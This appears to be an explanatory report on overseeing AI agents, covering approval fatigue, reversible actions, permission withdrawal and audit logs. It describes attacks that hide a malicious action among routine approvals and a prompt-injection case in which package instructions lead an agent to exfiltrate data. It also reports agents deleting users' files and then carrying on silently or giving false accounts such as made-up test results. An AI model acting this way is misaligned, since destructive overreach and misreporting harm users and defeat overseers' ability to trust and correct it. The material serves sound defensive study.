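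*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) hints at how quickly alertness fades. Its 36 participants reviewed an agent's finished code rather than answering approval prompts. They resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but a good agent produces long runs of correct work, so its users may seldom be as alert as they are just after a failure. They also may not notice the lapse, since participants gave high confidence ratings in 79% of the tasks where they left a hidden defect in place.

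### When more prompts make oversight less safe

If each prompt uses up some attention, adding prompts can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this by treating the reviewer's reliability as something that the software wears down. The chance that she catches a harmful action on her *n*th prompt is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is her capacity, the number of prompts she can review before she starts to tire. Up to that point she catches everything. After it, her reliability falls by two percentage points per prompt until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she catches every harmful action up to the 25th prompt, 80% at the 35th, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

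For a small example, suppose that an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them harmful. An automated check ranks them by risk, and the software asks about the riskiest and lets the rest run. The check is imperfect, so 4 of the harmful actions are in its top 10 and 8 are in its top 40. If the harmful actions are evenly spaced among the prompts, the formula gives:

| The software asks about | Harmful actions she sees | Harmful actions she catches | Harmful actions that go through |
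|---|---|---|---|
| The riskiest 10 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| The riskiest 40 | 8 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| All 100 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The middle policy is the best of the three. With 10 prompts, she is fully alert but never sees most of the harmful actions, and with 100, she sees them all but is so tired that she catches only about half.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard to judge, and used a language model to score the risk of each. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the safest policy was to ask for approval of 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking for approval of every action let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy was to ask for approval of 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when asking about every action.

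An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious system asked the reviewer to approve 88% of routine actions. After 50 routine actions, the reviewer was so worn down that the attack succeeded 40% of the time. A system that asked the reviewer to approve 26% kept the attack's success rate at zero until there were about 100 routine actions, but it also failed when there were enough of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's work on "agent traps" anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

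Turan acknowledges that the hump-shaped result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The study had no human participants. One author labelled the 125 actions, and three AI-simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which were risky. The formula also leaves out recovery during breaks and treats trivial and difficult prompts as requiring the same attention.

The most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches every harmful action. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early on. If they kept up that rate for the first 50 prompts and then dropped to 5%, the three policies in the example above would catch about 0.7, 1.4 and 1.1 of the 10 harmful actions. Asking about 40 actions would still be best, but more than eight harmful actions would get through under any of the policies. Cutting the number of prompts would help such reviewers only a little unless they also read the remaining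 ones properly.

### Where human review still has a place

Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand, yet it found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice and the finding are compatible if the person reviews only a few changes, understands the system and expects trouble, none of which was true of the testers. But the advice does little good if the user reaches those changes after an hour of approving routine commands, or if the prompt looks the same as all the others.

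An organisation that relies on human approval can check whether that approval works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, so that a missed error is direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has slipped. They also suggest rotating reviewers between tasks and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits when the work is approved. Planted errors would let a company run a version of Anthropic's experiment on its own staff and systems. They would also make bad requests more common, which might keep reviewers more alert, though checking them would take up some of the reviewers' attention.

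Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic had hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

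Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second package to download some files before running the tests. The second package secretly steals data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this attack. A person would also have trouble stopping it, because the command would look like an ordinary setup step.

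He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. If the assistant can't permanently delete mail, neither the owner of the inbox nor a classifier has to notice the one request in a thousand that would destroy something she needs.

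## When can undo replace approval in advance?

Taking away an agent's access prevents harm most reliably, but an inbox assistant that can't remove mail isn't much help with tidying. A compromise is to let it remove mail only in ways the owner can reverse. If the assistant moves the 212 messages to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, she has that long to realise the landlord's notice is missing and put it back, instead of having to spot it beforehand.

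Undo can replace approval in advance for some actions, but not all. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. Archiving a newsletter meets all three requirements, but sending a reply to a client fails the third, even if the assistant keeps a copy of everything.

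Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. In the inbox, they would look roughly like this:

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Searching for messages from a shop | Act without asking |
| Restorable | Archiving a newsletter | Act, then tell the owner |
| Compensable | Booking a train ticket that she can cancel for a small fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
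| Hard to recover | Giving someone access to the mailbox | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Replying to a client | Never act without her authorisation |

The number of approval prompts that undo would save depends on the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking for approval only before those calls would mean about eight prompts per thousand calls. But Claude classified the calls, and nearly half were for software engineering, where much of the work is editing files.

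Waghmare and Sufi got a less encouraging result when they replayed recorded agent runs from simulated office, banking and customer-service tasks. Their scheme would have produced about 1,900 approval prompts in 1,209 harmless runs, the same as a rule of asking before every change. Saving copies of files first would have removed only one of them. Undo can replace many prompts when an agent edits files, but few when it mainly makes bookings, payments and changes to customers' accounts.

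### Four ways to make actions reversible

| Method | How it works | What it restores | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Keeps earlier versions of files | Any version it has saved | Unsaved work and files it doesn't track |
| Checkpoints | Copies files automatically at set points in the agent's work | Tracked files as they were at that point | Untracked changes and effects on outside services |
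| Staging | Holds changes apart from the real files until a person commits them | Everything, if she discards the changes before committing | Anything that has already left the staging area, such as a sent message |
| Delay before sending | Holds a message or payment for a set time | The chance to cancel during the delay | Anything after the delay ends |

All four take effect before the damage, so they can help even when an agent works too fast for anyone to stop it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted more than 460 files a second.

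Version history is the most familiar method. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted William Baude's current syllabus and a year of his lecture notes in November 2026, but the cloud storage service Dropbox still had the files. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a Swedish television series whose backup had failed, so the season had to be cut again from raw footage. (The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.) A company that relies on a backup instead of an approval prompt should first check that it can restore from it.

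Programmers usually keep their version history in Git. Git doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has set it to ignore, and it stores the history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report of an agent that deleted this folder, destroying at least 76 commits that the developer hadn't yet uploaded.

Checkpoints are saved automatically, so the user doesn't have to remember to save. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) explains how they work in OpenDev, a coding agent. The harness logs a file's contents before its editing tools change the file. It also takes a snapshot in a hidden Git repository at every step that modifies files. The undo command compares the current files with the snapshot and restores those that differ.

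Effects outside the computer are harder to reverse. *AgentRewind* (2026), which describes another checkpoint system, notes that a rewind does not undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to some remote data, so if an agent creates a file and registers it in a database, a rollback undoes both. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to undo outside effects such as payments.

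A delay is useful for actions that nobody can take back. The "undo send" feature in many mail programs holds a message for a few seconds, which is enough for someone who notices a typing error just after pressing Send. An assistant that answers mail overnight would have to hold its replies until its owner is expected to be awake. If she oversleeps, the replies go out unseen, so important ones should still wait for her approval.

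None of these methods can take back information that someone has already received. If an agent leaks a password, the owner can change it, but a stranger may already have used it. If an agent emails confidential prices to a client who reads them, the client will still know the prices after a follow-up apology. A sent payment can be recovered only if the recipient or the bank cooperates.

### How undo can erase later work

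Suppose the assistant wrongly rewrites one paragraph of a shared contract, and a colleague then corrects a different paragraph. If the owner restores the version from before the assistant's edit, she removes both the assistant's mistake and her colleague's correction.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a small text file after a later edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. The second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it kept the later edit but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both were on the same line, it made no change and left the decision to a person.

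Even closing a browser tab can't always be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting and is used by many webmail sites, was lost in all three. A developer who wants to let an agent close tabs without asking would need to test whether text is restored on the sites and browsers the agent will use.

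### Recovery in 290 public reports

The broadest evidence on how often users recover from agents' mistakes comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, excluding duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of software vulnerabilities (11). Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports and a demonstrated attack in 49. The figures on recovery leave out the other 83 because they described weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

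Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable: 23% lost all the data and 17% lost some of it. Another 29% took substantial effort to fix, and 31% were easy to fix. People seldom publicly report mistakes they reversed quickly, so 40% probably overstates how often agents' mistakes are permanent. The reports mostly concern coding agents, though some of the losses were ordinary documents. One desktop agent copied the empty placeholders of files stored in iCloud, Apple's storage service, and then deleted the originals, which destroyed 110 legal documents.

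In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where a project's own version history would not have helped.

People can only use undo if they know that something went wrong, and the agents often didn't tell them. Where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, but the share is probably lower for agents' mistakes in general, because people who never notice a loss don't report it.

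As described in the previous section, approval prompts had often failed. So had automatic filters, which check a command's text and not its effect. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a system that tracks changes to the files themselves.

### How YoloFS works

Their system, YoloFS, is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and finds files. It sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary filesystem, so it can record every change the agent's commands make to files. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious package:

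1. **Staging.** The agent runs the build command without a prompt. YoloFS puts new and changed files in separate storage and keeps a map of where the current version of each file is. The agent's next commands use the changed versions, while the real files stay as they were.
2. **Access rules.** The package tries to read the user's private login key. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS holds up the attempt and asks her about that particular file. She can answer once or set a lasting rule for the file or its folder, so the rules become more precise as the work goes on. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses.
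3. **Snapshots.** After the command, YoloFS marks the point in its log and gives the agent a list of the files that changed and any access it refused. The agent can go back to the previous snapshot and try a different package. The log keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still inspect them.
4. **Final commit.** The user reviews the overall changes along with the access decisions. She can apply the changes to the real files, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes or alter the rules.

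YoloFS records each snapshot as a mark in the log instead of making another full copy, so hundreds of snapshots don't slow the agent's work. In a test on the Linux source code, committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

Zhong and colleagues first tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked in all 11, but its prompts showed the command without its effects. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11. In one of these, a tool meant to check code for errors deleted two files, so the agent restored the earlier snapshot.

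In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. One script copied a program's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original folder, which the agent treated as normal for a deployment. YoloFS still held all these changes for review, so a user could have rejected them. But no users took part, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, and a missing folder is easier to notice there than among hundreds of changes.

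The second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 98% of them without YoloFS and 99% with it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of interactions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex without YoloFS also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, because its sandbox allows most work inside the project. A script answered every prompt with "allow". The interaction counts include only permission requests, not the final review, which would still take the user time.

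YoloFS protects files only. If the agent sends an email or changes an online calendar, the effect is immediate and there is nothing to discard.

### What Claude Code's checkpoints cover

Claude Code has a simpler undo feature. According to Anthropic's documentation, it creates a checkpoint every time the user sends a prompt. The user can enter "/rewind", choose an earlier prompt from a list, and restore the files, the conversation or both to that point. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

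The feature tracks changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools. It does not cover:

- files that a shell command changed or deleted
- most edits by sub-agents
- most edits that the user or another session made to other files
- files that are links to, or share their contents with, files elsewhere on the computer, which a rewind skips with a warning

The first gap is the most serious, because agents often delete and move files with shell commands. If an agent deletes a folder this way and makes no other edits, the rewind menu has no option to restore files. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control such as Git for permanent history.

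YoloFS covers shell commands because it works at a lower level, and by default it takes a snapshot after each command instead of at each user prompt. It also doesn't change the real files until the commit, whereas Claude Code changes them immediately. But YoloFS runs only on Linux and needs setting up, while Claude Code's checkpoints are automatic. A Claude Code user can reduce the risk further by committing her work to Git before a large task and keeping a backup where the agent can't reach it.

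### Is a careless review any better than a careless prompt?

A final review lets the user see what happened, not just what the agent proposed to do. But someone who is tired of prompts can also commit 300 staged changes without reading them.

Data on reviews of agent-written code suggest that this could be common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in open-source projects. Of those with a review, 59% had been reviewed only by AI. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment, though. In projects that also had human-written pull requests, 35% of the human-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 29% of the agents'.

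When people do take part in a review, they don't necessarily rush it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, where people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code.

Even if people review no more carefully than they answer prompts, undo lets them correct mistakes later. When a team merges a bad pull request without reading it, the old code stays in the version history, and the team can restore it once the fault appears. If the owner of the inbox carelessly approves a permanent deletion, she can't reverse it. Staging protects the original files only until the commit, so a product also needs to keep the old versions for some time afterwards.

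The rule from earlier for when to show a prompt, *p* × *H* × *c* > *I*, can include this. Let *d* be the chance that the owner discovers a mistake while she can still reverse it, and *R* the cost of reversing it. The harm to expect from a mistake is then no longer *H* but

*H*′ = *d* × *R* + (1 − *d*) × *H*

Take the deletion of 212 messages again, with a 5% chance of a mistake that would cost $500. Suppose it costs $5 of the owner's time to put things right from the bin. As before, she catches 5% of mistakes if the prompt gives only the number of messages and 40% if it lists the senders. All these figures are invented:

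| Chance that she discovers the mistake in time | Expected harm per mistake | Saving from the prompt with only a number | Saving from the prompt that lists senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (permanent deletion) | $500 | $1.25 | $10.00 |
| 80% | $104 | $0.26 | $2.08 |
| 98% | $15 | $0.04 | $0.30 |

If an interruption again costs 50 cents and the chance of discovery is 80%, having the bin means the vague prompt is no longer worth her time, but the better prompt still is. If the chance of discovery is 98%, the assistant should move the messages without asking.

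It is hard to make the owner of an inbox more likely to discover a deletion, because she may not miss a message she never knew had arrived. Keeping deleted mail for a year instead of a month would help. So would a weekly list of the people whose messages the model deleted, provided that the harness compiles it from its own records rather than from the model's account of what it did.

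## How can a user withdraw permission already given?

Withdrawing permission stops an agent from doing more, unlike undo, which reverses what it has already done. The owner of the inbox has granted three kinds of permission. She let the assistant's vendor use her personal data, for instance to personalise answers or train models. She also gave the assistant access to her mail account and authority to act, for instance by archiving newsletters without asking.

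Products usually have separate settings for different permissions, so withdrawing one leaves the others in place. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that changing when ChatGPT must ask before using an app doesn't disconnect the app. A user who switches from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask" will see more prompts, but ChatGPT can still access her account in that app. Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't disconnect the account either.

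### As easy to withdraw as to give

Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time. The company must tell them so before they consent, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Anything the company lawfully did with the data before the withdrawal remains lawful.

The rule applies only when a company relies on consent. The GDPR allows other legal grounds, such as fulfilling a contract with the person, meeting a legal obligation or pursuing a legitimate interest. According to the European Commission's *What if somebody withdraws their consent*, the company must delete the data after a withdrawal unless it can rely on another ground. The assistant's vendor might rely on its contract with the owner to process an email she wants summarised, on tax law to keep her invoices, and on consent to train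 models on her chats. If so, withdrawing consent would affect only the training.

Studies of cookie banners, the boxes in which websites ask permission to track visitors, suggest that many companies don't follow the rule. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) found that 35 of 158 websites required extra steps to withdraw permission. Another 32 used a substantially different interface for withdrawing than for accepting. At least one website made users subscribe, and so hand over more personal data, before they could withdraw.

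Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, built software that clicks through cookie banners and records what happens. To check its accuracy, they labelled 500 websites by hand. They could find no way to withdraw consent on 172 of them, and classed withdrawal as hard on 249. They counted it as hard if any of these was true:

- The first screen didn't mention that users could withdraw.
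- Finding the control took more than two steps.
- Completing the withdrawal took more than two clicks or similar actions.
- Withdrawing took more actions than consenting.

The definition of hard withdrawal is broad enough to include Imperial College London's website, which had a cookie icon in the corner for changing the choice but didn't mention withdrawal in its first banner. Singh and colleagues also found that websites with hard withdrawal set 25% more cookies on average. The obstacles may not cause this difference, since a website that earns more from tracking has more reason both to set cookies and to discourage withdrawal.

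These figures may not carry over to AI assistants, many of which earn money from subscriptions instead of advertising. But anyone can apply the last three tests to an assistant by counting clicks.

### How an assistant gets and loses access to an account

The owner doesn't normally give the assistant her email password. Instead, the vendor and the mail provider use OAuth, a standard way for one service to get limited access to an account on another:

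1. The vendor sends her to a page run by the mail provider, which lists the scopes, or kinds of access, that the assistant wants. Reading mail and sending mail can be separate scopes.
2. If she agrees, the provider issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant must present with each request. It usually also issues a refresh token.
3. When the access token expires, the vendor uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking her again.
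4. When she disconnects the assistant, the provider should revoke the refresh token, so the vendor can't get any more access tokens.

The last access token may still work for a while after the owner withdraws permission. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires providers that follow it to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. Some access tokens are self-contained, so the mail server can check them without contacting the server that issued them. This saves time, but the mail server may keep accepting a token after the owner has withdrawn permission. Other tokens work like reference numbers that the mail server has to look up each time, so a revocation takes effect at the next request.

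Short-lived access tokens limit how long an assistant can keep its access after the owner disconnects it. If a token lasts *L* minutes and the owner disconnects the assistant *t* minutes after the provider issued the token, the assistant could keep its access for up to *L* − *t* minutes. With a one-hour token that is 20 minutes old, that is 40 minutes, enough for an agent making one change a second to make 2,400 changes. If the assistant is deleting the owner's mail, she should therefore stop it before disconnecting it.

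Even an immediate revocation can take time to reach all of a provider's servers. Lodderstedt and colleagues also specify that if the server replies that it is unavailable, the vendor must assume the token still exists. A product that displays "Disconnected" as soon as the owner clicks the button could therefore be wrong.

A user can usually disconnect a service from within the AI product or from the service's own settings. When a user disconnects a service from Claude, Anthropic deletes its tokens for that service. The user can also revoke Claude's access in the service's settings. Doing both is safer because, although a vendor that deletes its copy of a token can no longer use it, a thief with another copy could use it until it expires or the service that issued it revokes it.

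Partial withdrawal is harder because users can't always choose which scopes to grant. ChatGPT users can choose which Google apps to connect, but they must approve every permission ChatGPT requests for those apps, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. Claude requests the scopes that a service lists as necessary, but if the service doesn't list any, Claude may request more access than it needs. A user who wants her assistant to read mail but never send it may therefore have to set that limit in the assistant's own settings. The vendor's software then enforces the limit, but the mail provider would still accept a request to send.

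### What can continue after she disconnects

Suppose the owner has used the assistant for six months and now disconnects her mailbox:

| What may continue | Why | How she can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an unexpired token | The mail server may accept it until it expires | Stop any current run, then revoke access at the mail provider too |
| Copies of messages and files | Earlier chats and saved files contain them | Delete those chats and files |
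| Stored memories | The product saves them separately from the connection | Delete the memories and the chats that contain the same facts |
| A scheduled task | It may use saved files or another connected account | Pause or delete the task |
| The effect of her data on trained models | The vendor has already used the data | She can only prevent its use in later training |

According to ChatGPT's documentation, disconnecting an app stops future access through that account but doesn't automatically delete chats, saved files or memories. At work, an administrator may also have set up a synced index of company files. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* notes that syncing can continue for other authorised users after one person disconnects.

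ChatGPT can run a task whenever a new message arrives in Gmail. OpenAI tells users to pause or delete the task to stop it from processing new mail. Disconnecting Gmail also stops ChatGPT from monitoring the mailbox. Turning off the prompts that ChatGPT suggests from connected data does not stop existing tasks, although a user could reasonably expect it to.

Google's Gemini similarly separates access from memory. Google's instructions for removing a fact that Gemini learned from a connected app are to disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains the fact. Gemini may still find the fact in an old chat if users only disconnect the app, or in the app if they only delete the chats. If the fact came from an email, deleting that email may not affect Gemini's answers until days later.

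Google says Gemini also can't connect to Gmail and other Workspace services unless the user turns on a setting called Keep Activity. That setting saves her chats to her account, so to let Gemini search her mail, she has to accept saved chats that she may later need to delete.

A simpler design is to store less. In Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral AI, the basic connectors for services such as Gmail fetch information only when the user makes a request. Mistral AI's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector* explains that the company stores no lasting copy of the mailbox, so there is none to delete. Le Chat's "Knowledge Connectors" work differently. If Le Chat quoted an email in a chat, the quotation would presumably remain there after the user disconnects Gmail.

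### Withdrawing data from training

OpenAI and Anthropic let consumers turn off the use of their chats for training, and both treat data from connected services differently from what users type. OpenAI says it doesn't train its general models directly on data from connected Google apps, except when the user pastes the data into a chat, submits a conversation containing it as feedback, or gets a ChatGPT response that includes it. The last exception could cover a lot, because a summary of an email includes some of its contents. If the user has turned off "Improve the model for everyone", OpenAI doesn't use the app data to improve its models even when it appears in a chat.

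Anthropic likewise does not train on raw content from connected services, but it may train on anything copied directly into the conversation. It also does not train on incognito chats, even when the user allows training on other chats.

A Claude user who changes her mind about letting Anthropic train on her chats can turn training off. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings*, this keeps new and previously stored chats out of future training runs. Her data remains in models Anthropic has already trained and in any training that has already started. For example, if a training run that includes her February chats starts on 1 March, turning the setting off on 2 March is too late to keep them out of that run.

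Even when a user has turned training off, Anthropic may also use conversations flagged by its safety systems to improve its safety models and enforce its policies. While training is on, Anthropic may keep data in a de-identified form for up to five years. Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days. OpenAI also schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

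### How one click becomes a standing permission

Permission often outlasts the task the user gave it for. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, the prompt can offer both "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text in the command. According to Anthropic, the second answer saves a rule in a settings file that applies to all future sessions in that project. By contrast, permission to edit files without further prompts lasts only until the session ends.

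One click on "don't ask again" can also create several rules. If the agent combines several commands into one, the click saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. Anthropic limits the risk by offering this option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow.

To withdraw a permission in Claude Code, the user types "/permissions", which lists every rule and the file it comes from, and deletes the rule. She can do this while the agent is working, and the deletion takes effect from the next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, Claude Code ran the command only after the agent had finished its turn, so she had to stop the agent to withdraw a permission sooner.

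Standing permissions had become common by June 2026, when 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again", but this figure includes people who later reversed the choice. Checks were bypassed from the start in 25% of sessions, though a few heavy users could account for many of them.

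The rules were often very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed all commands for a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Either about half or almost all of the people who had written rules had therefore allowed practically everything, depending on whether these are percentages of people with rules or of all active users.

Auto mode only suspends such rules, so they take effect again when a user switches to manual approval for a delicate job. She may expect closer control, but her old Python rule lets Python commands run without a prompt or a classifier check.

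In ChatGPT, granting a standing permission can also be much quicker than withdrawing it. Some approval prompts for personal accounts include "Always allow", which takes one click. To reverse it, the user may have to open the settings, select the plugins page, choose the app, open the account's menu, select its settings, choose the default permission and save. Those seven clicks would fail the last three of Singh and colleagues' tests. Article 7(3) concerns consent to the use of personal data, so it may not apply to permission to send an email, but the same standard would be useful here. After the user clicks "Always allow", the chat could show a notice with a button to reverse the choice, and show the button again with each later action under that permission.

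### Expiry dates, task limits and a list of permissions

A permission with an expiry date ends even if the user forgets about it, but the user has to renew any permissions they still want. A user with 12 standing permissions that each last 30 days will get about 12 renewal requests a month, and may begin to approve them without reading them.

Alternatively, a product could let a permission lapse only after a period without use. If she regularly uses nine of the 12, those nine continue without the product asking her about them, and the other three lapse. This removes abandoned permissions, but not one that an agent uses every night for a purpose she no longer wants. A product could set fixed expiry dates only for payments, deletions and other actions with serious consequences, and let other permissions lapse when they go unused.

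Limiting a permission to one task avoids both problems, because the permission ends with the work. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* describes a version of this for Claude in shared work channels. Claude can use an employee's connected accounts for a request she makes, but not for a colleague's request in the same channel or for routines that Claude starts there on its own. A similar rule could let the inbox assistant delete promotions during Friday's tidy-up but require a new request the following week.

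Users also need to find the permissions they have given. Anthropic provides a page where Claude users can see their connected services, review their access and disconnect them. Kolleno's *Manage and Disconnect MCP Apps*, a help page from a small business-software vendor, describes a more detailed list. For each connected app, the list shows when the user granted access, when the app last used it, when the access expires and which companies' data the app can reach. The "last used" date helps users spot an app they had forgotten or one that was active while they were on holiday.

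A list of permissions in one product covers only that product. The mail provider may have its own list of every app with access to the mailbox, while rules for shell commands could be in a file on the user's computer and training choices on a privacy page. A complete list would include data use, account access and authority to act. When a user removes a permission, it would also help to show which chats, memories and tasks would remain, with an option to delete them at the same time.

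### When other people never gave permission

The owner can withdraw her own consent, but her mailbox also contains messages from clients who never agreed to let an AI company process them. The same problem is more visible with AI meeting recorders, because one participant can turn one on and record everyone.

*Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), a proposed class action filed in California in August, challenged a tool that transcribes Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams meetings for its account holders. The plaintiffs in the now consolidated case allege that Otter.ai records people without the consent of everyone present and uses the recordings to train its models without adequate disclosure. Otter.ai argues that it isn't a third party listening in, because it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or meeting host.

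On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main wiretapping, privacy and biometric claims against Otter.ai to proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims, but let the plaintiffs amend them. She found the remaining allegations plausible enough for the case to continue, but did not decide whether Otter.ai broke the law.

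The training allegation mattered to the decision. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the court found it plausible that Otter.ai had kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes. That allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the company was an eavesdropper and not just the host's note-taking tool. A host's permission to take notes may therefore not protect a vendor that also uses the conversation to develop its products.

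*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed in July 2026 against Granola, another AI notetaker. Granola allegedly captures sound from the user's own computer instead of sending a visible bot into the meeting, so other participants may not see it at all. It offers notices to them, but the user has to turn these on. The complaint also alleges that on some plans Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Participants without an account cannot opt out themselves.

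In *Thele v. Google*, Gmail users objected that Google had turned on Gemini features by default. A court dismissed their complaint in July 2026 because they hadn't shown a concrete injury. Bleicher and Landis report that the court also found the users lacked standing to seek an order against the features, because they could turn the features off. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. Someone recorded in another person's meeting has no such setting. If she objects halfway through, she can leave the call or ask the host to stop the recorder, but neither would erase what the vendor has already captured. A recorder could give her more control by announcing itself to everyone by default and sending each participant a deletion link that works without an account.

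## How can a log separate human decisions from AI recommendations?

After six months, the owner of the inbox may notice that a client's message is gone and want to know who decided to delete it. She may have approved the deletion herself, or a standing permission from the spring or a classifier may have allowed it. A simple activity log would show "message deleted" in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, she needs an audit trail, which is a protected record of what the assistant proposed, who or what decided, and what happened next.

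### One log entry in full

Suppose the assistant asks to delete 212 messages permanently, and the prompt lists the senders. The owner spots her landlord, takes his message off the list and chooses the bin instead of permanent deletion. A full entry could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Software | The exact versions of the model and the harness, and the permission rules in force |
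| Request | The owner typed "Tidy my inbox" at 9:02 |
| Proposal | Permanently delete 212 messages, with the mail server's number for each |
| What the prompt showed | Its full text, at 9:14:05; the owner opened the list of 38 senders |
| Decision | Edited at 9:14:52; the owner removed one message and chose the bin |
| Who or what decided | The owner, through the app on her phone |
| Action | The harness moved 211 messages to the bin; the mail server confirmed all 211 at 9:14:55 |
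| Reversal | The owner restored six messages two days later, in a new entry that refers to this one |

A log needs separate fields for the assistant's proposal and the action taken. A log of actions alone would show that the assistant put 211 messages in the bin, which was reasonable, but not that it had planned to destroy the landlord's notice. A vendor that used such logs to check how often its assistant proposes bad deletions would count this case as a success.

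The log should also contain the text of the prompt, because vendors reword their prompts. If the owner discovers a loss a year later, she can check whether the prompt listed the senders that day or gave only a number. Logging the model version lets her find everything a version proposed if the vendor learns that it misreads dates.

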